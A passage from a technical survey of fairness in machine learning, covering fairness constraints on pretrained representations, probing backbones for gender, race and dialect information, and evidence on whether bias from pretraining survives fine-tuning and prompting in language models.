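Suppose the same people apply for a loan and for an insurance policy. Let f be 1 for those who will repay and g be 1 for those who will make no claim. The supplier wants Z to allow perfect prediction of both. It also wants every classifier on Z to satisfy equalized odds on both tasks, so that no user can discriminate. Since Z allows perfect prediction, f and g are classifiers on Z. A malicious lender could therefore use g to decide on loans, so g must have equal error rates across groups when f is the true label. For the same reason, f must have equal error rates across groups when g is the true label.

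Now sort each group into four cells: people with both good outcomes, only f, only g, or neither. The first requirement fixes the ratio of "both" to "only f" and the ratio of "only g" to "neither", the same in each group. The second fixes the ratio of "both" to "only g". If all the cells contain people, these ratios determine the share of each cell, so the two groups must have identical shares throughout. In particular, the same proportion of each group repays. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, no such Z exists. (The case where one label is the exact opposite of the other escapes the argument, but then there is really only one task.)

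The theorem rules out a fairness guarantee that holds no matter who uses the representation Z. Two honest users could still each train an accurate head on the same Z and satisfy equalized odds on their own tasks. Supporters of this view conclude that somebody has to check fairness separately for each task, once its labels are known.

### Fairness constraints on the last layer

Mao and colleagues started from a 2021 finding by Cherepanova and colleagues that training the whole network with a penalty for unfairness, the obvious way to constrain decisions, fails in large networks. A big enough network learns to classify every training image correctly. Every group then has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in the training data, so the penalty is zero and no longer affects the weights. On new images the network makes mistakes again, and it distributes them unfairly. Cherepanova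 and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the whole network on held-out images with the penalty, and it overfitted those too.

Mao and colleagues therefore constrain only the last layer. They first train a network called ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, with no attention to fairness, and freeze everything up to the last layer. Then they draw a balanced sample, which for CelebA has 1,569 images for each combination of gender and hair colour. On this sample they train a new last layer from scratch with the objective

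loss + α (gap in false positives + gap in false negatives),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The last layer has about a thousand weights, against some eleven million in the whole network, so it has far less room to memorise the sample.

The approach can only work if the frozen layers represent blond hair. To check this, Mao and colleagues took a network trained on the unbalanced photographs, whose test accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 26.8% in its worst group. They cut the hair out of the photographs, placed it on a grey background and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images. The worst group's accuracy on the remaining cut-outs was 86.3%, so Z already contained information about hair that the original last layer had used poorly.

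The main results for CelebA, averaged over twenty runs, are these:

| What Mao and colleagues trained | Gap in training | Gap in test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 |
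| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 |

Penalising the whole network eliminated the equalized odds gap in training but produced the largest gap in testing. Balancing and penalising only the last layer reduced the test gap to 0.107 and lowered accuracy by about two points. On UTKFace, a face dataset where the task was to distinguish people over 35 from younger ones, the gap was 0.141 with the penalised whole network and 0.026 with the balanced and penalised last layer. With the ImageNet backbone and CelebA, the full recipe reduced the gap to 0.062.

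The penalty needs the balanced sample because the paper's false-negative term divides the number of missed blonds of each gender by the number of all people of that gender, not just the blonds. About 24% of the women in CelebA are blond and 2% of the men, so on the raw data the term is zero when the false-negative rate for blond men is about twelve times the rate for blond women. On a balanced sample, the term is proportional to the gap between these two rates.

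The balanced sample included validation images that the frozen layers had not seen, so some of the advantage over whole-network training may come from fresh data. Mao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning other blocks of the network. Fine-tuning any block except the input layer avoided the overfitting, and the first block usually did best. Fine-tuning the last layer may therefore work more because the layer has few weights than because of its position.

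The table is good evidence for the argument about encoding and use. The last four rows share a backbone, so a probe would find the same amount of gender information in Z for each, yet the gap ranges from 0.107 to 0.327. People who favour removal can cite the same rows, because a user who skips the balancing and the penalty gets the larger gap.

### Separate thresholds for each group

An even lighter method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the cut-off at which a score becomes a positive decision. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the model selects 80% of the qualified people in group A and 60% of those in group B. If the developer lowers the cut-off for group B until the model selects 120 of its 150 qualified members, both true positive rates are 0.80. The lower cut-off also admits more unqualified people from group B. If it admits 22 more, the group's false positive rate becomes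 42/350 = 0.12, the same as in group A, and equalized odds holds. That would be a coincidence, since one cut-off per group can generally match one rate but not two. Matching both usually requires randomising some decisions.

OxonFair, a toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, searches for the best cut-offs. It sorts each group by score, uses running totals to count the correct and incorrect decisions at every possible cut-off, and then tries combinations across groups. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In their tests, the search took under a second for four groups and about 43 seconds for five.

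The search should use held-out data, for the same reason that whole-network penalties failed. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit enforces fairness on the training data. With a decision tree that had memorised UCI Adult, Fairlearn left a fairness gap of 0% on the training data but 8.8% on the test set. OxonFair, which uses held-out data, left a gap of 1.1% on the test set, and both were 81% accurate.

The main drawback of separate cut-offs is that they require knowing each person's group when making a decision, which lenders seldom do. The ban on disparate treatment may also apply, even when the cut-offs help the disadvantaged group. Delaney and colleagues describe their method as a form of positive discrimination and say it may be inappropriate in many situations for legal or ethical reasons.

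Their workaround is to estimate the group from the input. They train two linear heads on one backbone, f for the task and g for the group, and use the estimate to set the cut-off. If B(x) is the backbone's output and t the list of cut-offs, the decision depends on

f(x) − t · g(x) = (w_f − t w_g) · B(x) + (b_f − t b_g),

which is just another linear head. The developer can therefore merge the two and ship a network of the original shape that never asks for anyone's gender. It still treats people differently according to their apparent gender, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that other fairness methods may do the same less visibly.

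The merged head depends on Z containing S. If gender had been erased from the backbone, g could not estimate it and the correction would fail. The correction worked well on CelebA, where the network can usually infer gender from a face. For attributes that depend on gender, the true positive rate gap fell from 26.4 to 3.9 points and accuracy from 86.7% to 85.8%, while an adversary that tried to remove gender left a gap of 25.0. On the hate speech data the gap fell from 21.4 to 2.1 points, but accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 84.7%. Delaney and colleagues had tuned the cut-offs in that run for the F1 score, which depends on finding the rare hateful messages, and it rose from 40.8 to 44.6. Using people's recorded gender instead of the estimate did not reliably improve the results, so they blame the shortage of positive examples.

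### Users and tasks that nobody can foresee

A 2026 comparison by Sohn and colleagues also favours intervening when the task classifier is trained. They compared their method, which alters a dataset before release so that models trained on it will be fairer, with two methods that build a demographic parity constraint into classifier training. On three tables of census data, the constrained classifiers had slightly better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The researchers expected this because such methods optimise the final classifier directly. None of the tests involved a pretrained backbone.

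They still recommend altering the data when a distributor doesn't know who will use it. Balanced samples, penalties and group cut-offs all require the user to have group labels, some skill and the wish to be fair. Altering the data before distributing it requires none of these from the user, and can also protect people from old systems that nobody can retrain.

Supporters of removal can make this reply formal, because the best probe's accuracy sets an upper bound on the demographic parity gap. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) adds a second upper bound, based on how much uncertainty about the sensitive attribute S remains once the representation Z is known. Neither bound depends on the task labels, so for a fixed population both also apply to future tasks.

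*Fair Representation* (2021) extends the reply to other criteria. If the two groups have the same base rate, a representation can be perfectly fair and still separate the labels, and it then satisfies seven group fairness criteria exactly. If the base rates differ, it can satisfy them only approximately. The paper attributes this limit to conflicts among the criteria, which exist under any method.

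That is a reasonable answer to the base-rate bound, which constrains penalties and cut-offs just as much, but it does not answer the two-task theorem. A bank and an insurer with separate heads can both satisfy equalized odds on a representation that would fail Lechner and colleagues' test, if each checks that it does.

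## How much sensitive information pretrained representations hold

Both camps accept that a pretrained representation Z often reveals the sensitive attribute S. How much it reveals depends heavily on the input, with published results ranging from near-certainty about gender in biographies to a moderate signal about sex, race and age in census tables. The highest figures probably come from texts that state the attribute explicitly.

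### How a probe experiment works

To test a backbone for gender information, a researcher collects texts about people whose gender is on record, runs each text through the backbone with its weights frozen, and stores the resulting vectors. The researcher then trains a probe to predict gender from some of the vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest.

The split matters because long vectors make memorising easy. The language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can generally fit any gender labels for 4,000 texts perfectly, even random ones. So only accuracy on held-out texts shows that the vectors carry information about gender.

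A probe's accuracy also means little without the score for always guessing the larger group. In one widely used collection of tweets labeled for dialect, 63.1% of the tweets belong to the larger group, while in another the groups are equal. A probe with 64% accuracy beats that guess by only 0.9 points in the first collection but by 14 points in the second. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting balanced accuracy or the *AUC*, the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the group sizes.

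A second probe, trained on the raw input, shows what the backbone contributes. If this probe does just as well using only the words or table columns, the backbone has only preserved information already in the input.

Nonlinear probes are necessary too, since a linear one can miss an attribute that a small neural network recovers easily, as happened with Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors. Even a nonlinear probe can miss an attribute that is present if the probe is hard to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained an encoder to hide an attribute and then tested the result with several probes. Their neural networks scored at chance, while a support vector machine, which classifies a point by its similarity to selected training examples, reached about 80%. The neural networks caught up after the same vectors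 were compressed into fewer dimensions, which showed that they had failed earlier because they were hard to train, not because the attribute was gone.

For this reason Akbari and colleagues run ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and report the best score. Taking the best of ten scores on the same test set inflates the result. With about 100,000 test biographies, the random error of an accuracy near 50% is only 0.16 percentage points, so the inflation hardly matters. With a few hundred test cases, it could reach a few points.

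Larger probes do not necessarily detect more leakage. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a network with five hidden layers because they expect smaller ones to understate leakage. In Akbari and colleagues' comparison, however, a five-layer network and a set of random forests detected less than the mixture of two-layer networks and support vector machines.

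A low score is therefore hard to interpret. Akbari and colleagues suggest looking at training accuracy as well. If a flexible probe cannot fit even its own training examples, the groups probably overlap, though high training accuracy proves nothing. Simai and colleagues use a test that needs no probe. They measure the statistical dependence between the vectors and S, then check whether it stands out from the values they get by shuffling the labels 500 times. For tweets encoded with an unmodified BERT, 1,000 examples were enough to reject independence in all 20 of their samples.

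### Why an encoder cannot add information, and why pretraining still matters

If the encoder is fixed, Z is a function of the input X, and Z cannot contain more information about S than X does. This is the *data processing inequality*. Write I(S; Z) for the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. The information in X and Z together splits up in two ways:

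I(S; X, Z) = I(S; X) + I(S; Z | X) = I(S; Z) + I(S; X | Z).

Anyone who knows X can compute Z, so Z adds nothing and I(S; Z | X) = 0. Therefore

I(S; Z) = I(S; X) − I(S; X | Z) ≤ I(S; X).

The best possible probe on X is likewise at least as good as the best possible probe on Z, because if h is a probe on Z and f is the encoder, then h(f(X)) is a probe on X with the same accuracy. TabPFN also uses other rows to compute each person's vector, but once the user fixes those rows, the vector is a function of that person's record alone.

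The inequality compares ideal probes, which use every regularity in the population. Real probes have a limited form and learn from a limited number of examples, and they can predict S far better from Z than from X. Suppose the input is two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and S is their product. A linear probe fitted to the input by logistic regression does no better than chance, because neither number is correlated with S. If an encoder multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe on its output is always right. The encoder adds no information about S, but it puts the existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

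Pretraining also supplies knowledge of the world. A biography might mention Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. A probe on word counts learns nothing about "Spelman" from 500 labelled biographies if none of them contains the word. A language model has probably processed the name many times in pretraining, and may give this biography a vector similar to those of other Black women's biographies. A probe trained on 500 such vectors could then classify it correctly. In terms of the inequality, an ideal probe on the text could always have used the link between the college and the group, but the developer could not have learned that link from the 500 examples alone.

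This makes the inequality less reassuring than it seems. A firm that trains a last layer on a few hundred records is in the same position as the limited probe, so a pretrained backbone can give it access to S that it would not have had from those records alone. The backbone makes the task label easier to predict for the same reason, which is why firms use one.

One way to measure how easily S can be read from the vectors is the *minimum description length*. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, and the sender has to transmit everyone's value of S. The sooner a probe learns to predict S from the vectors, the fewer bits the sender needs. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, report this figure for gender in the Bias in Bios biographies. Without the vectors, the genders of their roughly 260,000 training examples would take nearly one bit each, or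 about 260 kilobits. With BERT's vectors, they take 2.7 kilobits. With a different encoder, the dialect labels of about 160,000 training tweets take 136.2 kilobits, so dialect is much harder to extract.

### Gender in biographies and dialect in tweets

Papers on concept erasure have to report how well a probe does before they remove anything, so they are a convenient source of results for unmodified models. In the table, BERT's vector comes from its special marker, and the vectors for DeepSeek and Llama, two families of large language models, are averages over all tokens.

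| Unmodified representation | Attribute | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | Gender | 99.4% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, biographies | Gender | at least 99.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, biographies | Gender | at least 99.4% | 53.7% |
| BERT, tweets | Dialect | about 80% | 50% |
| DeepMoji, tweets | Dialect | 88.0% | 50% |

The BERT figures come from Akbari and colleagues, the DeepSeek and Llama figures from Simai and colleagues, and the DeepMoji figure from Saillenfest and Lemberger. DeepMoji is a network trained on the emojis in tweets, and the version here was trained further on sentiment. Akbari and colleagues also applied their erasure method to GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and the trade-off between hiding gender and predicting occupation closely matched BERT's.

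These biographies probably still contained their pronouns, since Akbari and colleagues do not mention deleting them. A rule that counts pronouns in phrases like "she graduated in 1998" would then identify most people's gender without any neural network. In that case, the 99.4% gender figure shows that the backbone preserved explicit statements of gender, but it is weak evidence of whether the backbone can infer gender from anything else.

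The figure is much lower for biographies scrubbed of pronouns, on which the neural network of De-Arteaga and colleagues reached 68.2%. That network started from pretrained vectors for single words, so it is a weaker model than BERT, and a modern backbone might extract more. *What's in a Name?* (2019) tested a method for reducing bias on both versions of the dataset. It found smaller improvements on the scrubbed version, which it attributes to scrubbing having already removed most of the information about race and gender.

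*TaCo* (2023) calculates that in this dataset, someone who knows only a person's occupation can guess their gender with at least 62% accuracy, by guessing "woman" for nurses, "man" for surgeons and so on. Always guessing "man" gives 53.7%. Any representation that allows perfect prediction of occupation must therefore allow at least 62% accuracy for gender, however thoroughly it is scrubbed. Equalized odds permits this leakage because it comes only from the true label.

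A high probe score also does not show that a classifier trained for another purpose will use the attribute. Even if all the errors behind the 99.4% fell on women, the probe's balanced accuracy would be 0.993. By the bound from the case for removal, a head on BERT's vectors could then in principle produce a demographic parity gap of about 0.98 between men and women. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained an ordinary occupation classifier on BERT's vectors for the same dataset. For each of the 28 occupations, they took the absolute difference between the shares of women and men assigned to it, and these differences added up to 0.57. Half of this sum, about 0.29, is the largest gap a recruiter could create by selecting people by any set of predicted occupations. That gap is substantial, and part of it reflects the different jobs that men and women hold, but it is less than a third of what the vectors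 would permit.

The tweet datasets label each tweet as African-American English or Standard American English and treat this as the author's race. Simai and colleagues point out that these labels are dialect-based proxies and that nobody reported their own race. A probe accuracy of 80% therefore means that BERT's vectors distinguish the two dialects. Some Black authors write Standard American English on Twitter, and the experiment cannot show how well the vectors identify them. The result still matters for a fairness audit, because a classifier that treats one dialect worse will harm many of the people who use it.

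The amount of sensitive information a probe finds also depends on which position's vector it reads. Simai and colleagues added a fixed phrase to the end of each unscrubbed biography and probed Llama-2-7B's vector for the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. The probe predicted gender with 78.1% accuracy in a dataset where 53.7% of people are men. The model had processed the whole text, including any pronouns, but the vector at one position may not keep everything that an average over all positions would. A low score at one position is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network, and a developer should probe the vector that the head will receive.

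### Sex, race and age in census tables

There is less evidence for tabular models, but a comparison with the raw inputs is available. Kenfack and colleagues used the ACS Income records for Alabama and nanoTabPFN, a small, simplified version of TabPFN whose vectors have 192 numbers. They withheld the sensitive attribute S from the records of the people to be classified and then tried to recover it, using gender, race and age in turn as S. They restricted race to Black and White Americans and split age at 25.

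Probes predicted the three sensitive attributes with an average AUC of 0.783 from the raw columns and 0.746 from nanoTabPFN's vectors, where guessing gives 0.5. This drop fits the data processing inequality, since the model lost a little information about the attributes and added none. It also lost a little information about income, for which the AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.823. A fairness-trained version of the same model lowered the average AUC for the sensitive attributes to 0.542.

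An AUC translates into a statement about possible decisions. Suppose that J is the largest gap in selection rates that any cut-off on the probe's score can produce. The probe's AUC is then at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, and rearranging gives

J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

For an AUC of 0.746, J is at least 0.29. The same bound holds for the average J when the AUC is averaged over attributes, because the bound is a convex function of the AUC. Someone who wanted to discriminate could therefore use these vectors to select one group about 29 percentage points more often than the other, without seeing the withheld column.

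The paper calls these probes linear, but its description of the method names XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees. The results therefore don't directly show how much a linear head could exploit S. Tree models also suit raw table columns well, since they split on one column at a time, and they may struggle more when a network has spread the same information over 192 coordinates. Some of the drop from 0.783 to 0.746 may therefore come from the probe.

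The drop is also small compared with the noise. The 0.746 has a standard deviation of 0.10 over three random seeds and three attributes, though much of that probably reflects real differences between the attributes. The datasets have at most about 12,000 rows. Kenfack and colleagues computed vectors for the fifth of the rows they had set aside for testing and scored the probe on a fifth of those, which is fewer than 500 people. The experiment supports the claim that most of the information survives, but it cannot show whether the vectors are slightly more or less revealing than the columns.

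Like TabPFN, nanoTabPFN learned only from artificial tables, 300,000 in its case, so anything its vectors reveal about sex must come from patterns in the Alabama records. A text model can also contain knowledge of the world from pretraining, which makes it harder to predict leakage from the fine-tuning data alone.

### Inferring attributes from indirect cues

The clearest demonstration that language models use background knowledge in this way comes from prompting rather than probing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave language models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that the person lives in Melbourne, which is known for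 hook turns. Deleting place names would not have prevented this inference, because the comment contains none. Standard tools for anonymising text also gave little protection.

More recent work finds the same ability in settings closer to decisions about people. In the 2025 hiring experiments that found differences in interview rates between groups, models could infer a candidate's demographic group from the colleges listed on a CV. In the 2026 results on tweets, BERT's vectors separated the two dialects four times out of five, although the input included no statement about the author.

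Asking a model for a person's attributes and probing its vectors can give different results. A model may decline to guess someone's race, or guess badly, even though a probe can predict it from the model's vectors. Customers of commercial models who cannot see the vectors can only ask. Like probing, asking can show that an attribute is recoverable but cannot show that it is not. A correct guess also does not show whether the same inference affects the model's answer when someone asks only whether to interview the candidate.

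## Whether bias from pretraining survives adaptation in text models

A text model's vectors may reveal that a biography is about a woman, and the model may also associate surgeons with men. Most research on what survives adaptation has studied stereotypes like the second. Researchers call the stereotypes in a pretrained model *upstream* or *intrinsic* bias, and unequal treatment by the adapted model *downstream* or *extrinsic* bias. If upstream bias causes downstream bias, a supplier can make thousands of classifiers fairer by fixing one pretrained model. Otherwise, each developer has to reduce bias in their own task.

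### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

In its strong form, the bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes from pretraining pass through fine-tuning and cause harm in the new task. Steed and colleagues reason that, if so, upstream bias should predict downstream bias better than the fine-tuning data does. A weaker form holds that the pretrained model mostly determines the downstream harm, and a still weaker one holds only that some of the bias survives. Evidence against the strong form can be compatible with the weakest, and some papers that seem to contradict each other are testing different versions.

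### The test on RoBERTa

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to predict occupations from the scrubbed Bias in Bios biographies. To measure upstream bias, they inserted each occupation into templates such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". Let p be the probability that the model gives to the completed sentence and q its probability with the occupation hidden. The upstream bias for an occupation is then

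log(p_she / q_she) − log(p_he / q_he),

which is positive if the model links the job to women. Dividing by q corrects for how common each pronoun is. The downstream measure was the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates.

The other task was to detect toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless comments that contain a term for a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". For 50 such terms, Steed and colleagues compared the false positive rate on comments containing the term with the overall false positive rate. They measured upstream bias by how negative RoBERTa's predicted words were when it completed a sentence about a member of the group.

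Before fine-tuning, they then either replaced all the backbone's weights with random ones to erase its pretraining, added random noise to its word vectors, or applied SentDebias, a method for removing gender from vectors.

Without pretraining, the model's upstream bias was unrelated to that of the pretrained model, but its downstream bias was much the same. The downstream biases of the classifiers with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 across the 28 occupations and 0.64 across the identity terms in the toxicity task. A network with random weights contains no stereotypes about surgeons, so the classifier must have learned its occupational bias from the biographies.

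This is strong evidence that the task data alone can produce the bias, but weaker evidence that pretraining adds nothing, because a correlation does not measure the size of the bias. If pretraining doubled every occupation's log ratio, the correlation would still be 1. The models without pretraining were also less accurate, at 80.4% instead of 86.3% on biographies and 67.4% instead of 94.3% on comments. In the toxicity task, removing pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

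SentDebias finds a few directions v₁, …, v_k in which vectors for male and female versions of a sentence differ, and subtracts a vector h's components along them:

h′ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ.

The standard setting is γ = 1. Steed and colleagues varied γ and found that upstream bias fell as intended while downstream bias stayed roughly constant. At every setting, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Downstream biases with no debiasing and with γ = 50 had a correlation of 0.96. The γ = 50 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because debiasing multiplies the component along each direction by 1 − γ, which is zero at γ = 1 but −49 at γ = 50. The gender signal is then larger than before with its sign reversed, and fine-tuning can compensate by reversing the sign of a weight.

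To separate the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues ran a regression over all the models:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (upstream bias) + β₂ · (women's share of the occupation) + controls.

Upstream and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments, but most of this relationship disappeared once the regression included the task data. A 10% rise in women's share of an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the true positive rate ratio. A fall of 0.3 in the upstream measure, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, went with a 0.5% rise. That effect is tiny and opposite to what the hypothesis predicts.

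The toxicity results are less one-sided. An increase of one standard deviation in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and a 10% rise in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. The two increases are in different units, so the comparison is rough, but the upstream effect is not negligible. These results rule out the strong form for both tasks, but some transfer is still possible in the toxicity task.

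### Why cleaning the task data also failed

Steed and colleagues found that balancing the task data by gender hardly changed RoBERTa's downstream bias, though it should have helped if those data explain most of the bias. They discarded biographies from the more common gender in each occupation until there were as many men as women. The resulting bias had a correlation of 0.94 with the bias from the original data. They suggest that a gender ratio is only a proxy for the bias in a dataset, since balancing does not change the sentences in which words appear.

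For the toxicity task, deleting every training comment that mentioned an identity term eliminated the original pattern of bias across groups in a network trained without pretraining, leaving a correlation of 0.09 with that pattern. With pretrained RoBERTa, the correlation remained 0.93. The deletions lowered false positive rates somewhat, but the same groups remained worst off. The fine-tuned model classified the word "gay" as toxic even on its own.

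This is some of the best evidence for transfer in a paper known for arguing against it. If no training comment contains "gay", the classifier cannot have learned from labelled examples that the word is toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's vectors reflect how people use the word on the web, often as an insult, so the classifier treats it like the insults it saw in training. The classifier's bias therefore comes mainly from the task data, unless those data lack the relevant words, in which case it comes from pretraining.

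Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated Steed and colleagues' experiments with BERT instead of RoBERTa, five trials instead of ten, and 25 identity terms instead of 50. Their main results were the same. Changing the backbone had little effect on downstream bias, the regression gave more weight to the task data, and balancing the biographies had almost no effect. The replication shows that the result does not depend on RoBERTa, but because it used the same design and measures, it would share any flaw in how Steed and colleagues measured bias.

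However, Baksi and colleagues had more success with scrubbing the biographies, whose standard scrubbed version still contains words like "husband". They searched the biographies' vocabulary for the words whose BERT vectors were closest to "he" and "she", checked by hand that they were related to gender, and deleted the top 75. With pretrained BERT, bias then fell for every occupation. A second method, which scored each word by its position along a "gender direction" in an older set of word vectors and deleted those above a threshold, gave a very similar reduction. Averaging these scores over a biography also identified the subject's gender with 96% accuracy, without any gender labels. Both methods use vectors learned from general text to decide what to delete from the task data, so pretraining helped to find the proxies.

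### Upstream fixes that partly carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found more cause for optimism about fixing the backbone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing bias, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the remaining network on another task with no further attention to bias. In one version, they reduced bias by training against an adversary. In the other, the training loss included a penalty

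α Σ_w φ(w, x)²,

where φ(w, x) is how much the prediction changes when the word w, for example "Muslim", is deleted from the text x. The penalty teaches the classifier to give such words little weight.

The table shows results for the penalty method. The first two columns measure how unevenly false positives for hate speech are spread across 25 group terms, so lower is better. One is for a classifier trained on posts from the social network Gab, and the other is for a classifier trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The last column is a toxicity classifier's accuracy on tweets in African-American English. Nearly all of these tweets are presumably harmless, so higher is better.

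| Training | Gab | Stormfront | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the task directly | 20.0 | 11.5 | 78.8% |
| On a related dataset first, no bias reduction | 14.0 | 8.3 | 79.0% |
| On a related dataset first, with bias reduction | 12.2 | 6.9 | 80.3% |
| On the task directly, with bias reduction | 4.2 | 3.8 | 76.6% |

Reducing bias upstream gave fairer classifiers on all three tasks without hurting overall performance. But the second row already has much lower gaps than the first, so most of the improvement on Gab and Stormfront came from the extra training on related data. The further gains from bias reduction are smaller than the variation between training runs on Gab, and about the same size as that variation on Stormfront. The effect was clearer when Jin and colleagues used two halves of the same Gab dataset for the two stages. The gap was 17.7 without upstream bias reduction and 10.0 with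 it.

Transfer between less similar tasks was worse. After training on biographies, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the network to identify which person a pronoun refers to, then compared its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with its scores on sentences that contradict them. The difference was 10.5 points after ordinary training on biographies and 9.3 after training on them with an adversary, but only 8.0 when the network was trained on the pronoun task alone. Reducing several biases at once was also unreliable. One combination of Gab posts, tweets and biographies produced a useless classifier in five of six runs.

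Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the effect lasts. After the penalty, the group terms had little influence on the prediction, and the gradient of that influence with respect to the weights was also small, so early steps of fine-tuning barely changed the influence. The penalty affects how a classifier uses a word, which may explain why its effect survives fine-tuning better than the effect of subtracting a gender direction.

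### Prompted language models

None of these experiments covers prompting, which is now the most common way to use a large language model. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested it in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), using Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 40 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In "The mechanic called the nurse because she was late", for example, "she" could refer to either person. In half of the sentences, the grammar or context determines whom the pronoun refers to.

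Sivakumar and colleagues measured bias for each occupation as how much more often the model picks it when the pronoun is male than when it is female. They computed this from the model's ordinary next-word probabilities, and again from its answers to multiple-choice questions, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Across 40 occupations and five random seeds, the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the correlation was at least 0.97.

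They used a question-answering benchmark called BBQ-lite for other attributes. The lowest correlations they report are:

| Attribute | Correlation of at least |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

The correlations show that prompting leaves the pattern of bias in place, but the size of the bias can change considerably. For Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 percentage points for next-word prediction to 9.9 with a plain prompt, although the correlation remained 0.94. In Llama 3 8B, the difference fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points for sentences with a definite answer but rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7, for ambiguous sentences. A prompted model can resolve a pronoun correctly when the text gives enough information and rely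 on stereotypes when it does not. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim from these correlations. A high correlation is not very surprising, since both measurements come from the same weights and the same sentences.

Adding 20 to 100 solved examples to the prompt changed little. The correlation for Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.90 or above, whether the examples followed or contradicted stereotypes. The best mixture, with 100 anti-stereotypical examples weighted towards the most biased occupations, reduced the average bias from 27.8 to 15.1 points. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues instructed the models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. Without solved examples, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 25.8 points with the pro-equality instruction,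 27.8 with a neutral one and 32.8 with the misogynistic one. The correlation with the model's own bias stayed at 0.92 or above in all four models.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several published prompting remedies. Two methods that ask a model to explain or reconsider its answer made Llama 3 8B slightly more biased. A method that first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders reduced the model's average bias from 27.8 to 5.7 points. The researchers' own method adds a sentence that contradicts the usual stereotype, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". The table gives the correlation between each model's own bias and its bias after prompting.

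| Model | No remedy | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

No remedy worked well for all four models. A negative correlation also means the bias has changed direction, which is not the same as fairness. With reversed stereotypes, Llama 3 8B was still biased by an average of 18.1 points, and its accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 94.9% to 87.9%. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such instructions, but they tested only four models, and the strongest responded less to the placeholders than the 8B model did. Much more capable models have appeared since, so a prompt that failed in 2025 may work on them.

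### Fine-tuned large language models

Companies usually train a pretrained language model further before release, first on examples of good answers and then on human preferences or checkable tasks. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed stereotypes through this process in more than 780 saved versions of open models. They measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, for example "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" against the same sentence with "diligent". In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, this preference appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language ability, and stayed mostly stable through all later stages.

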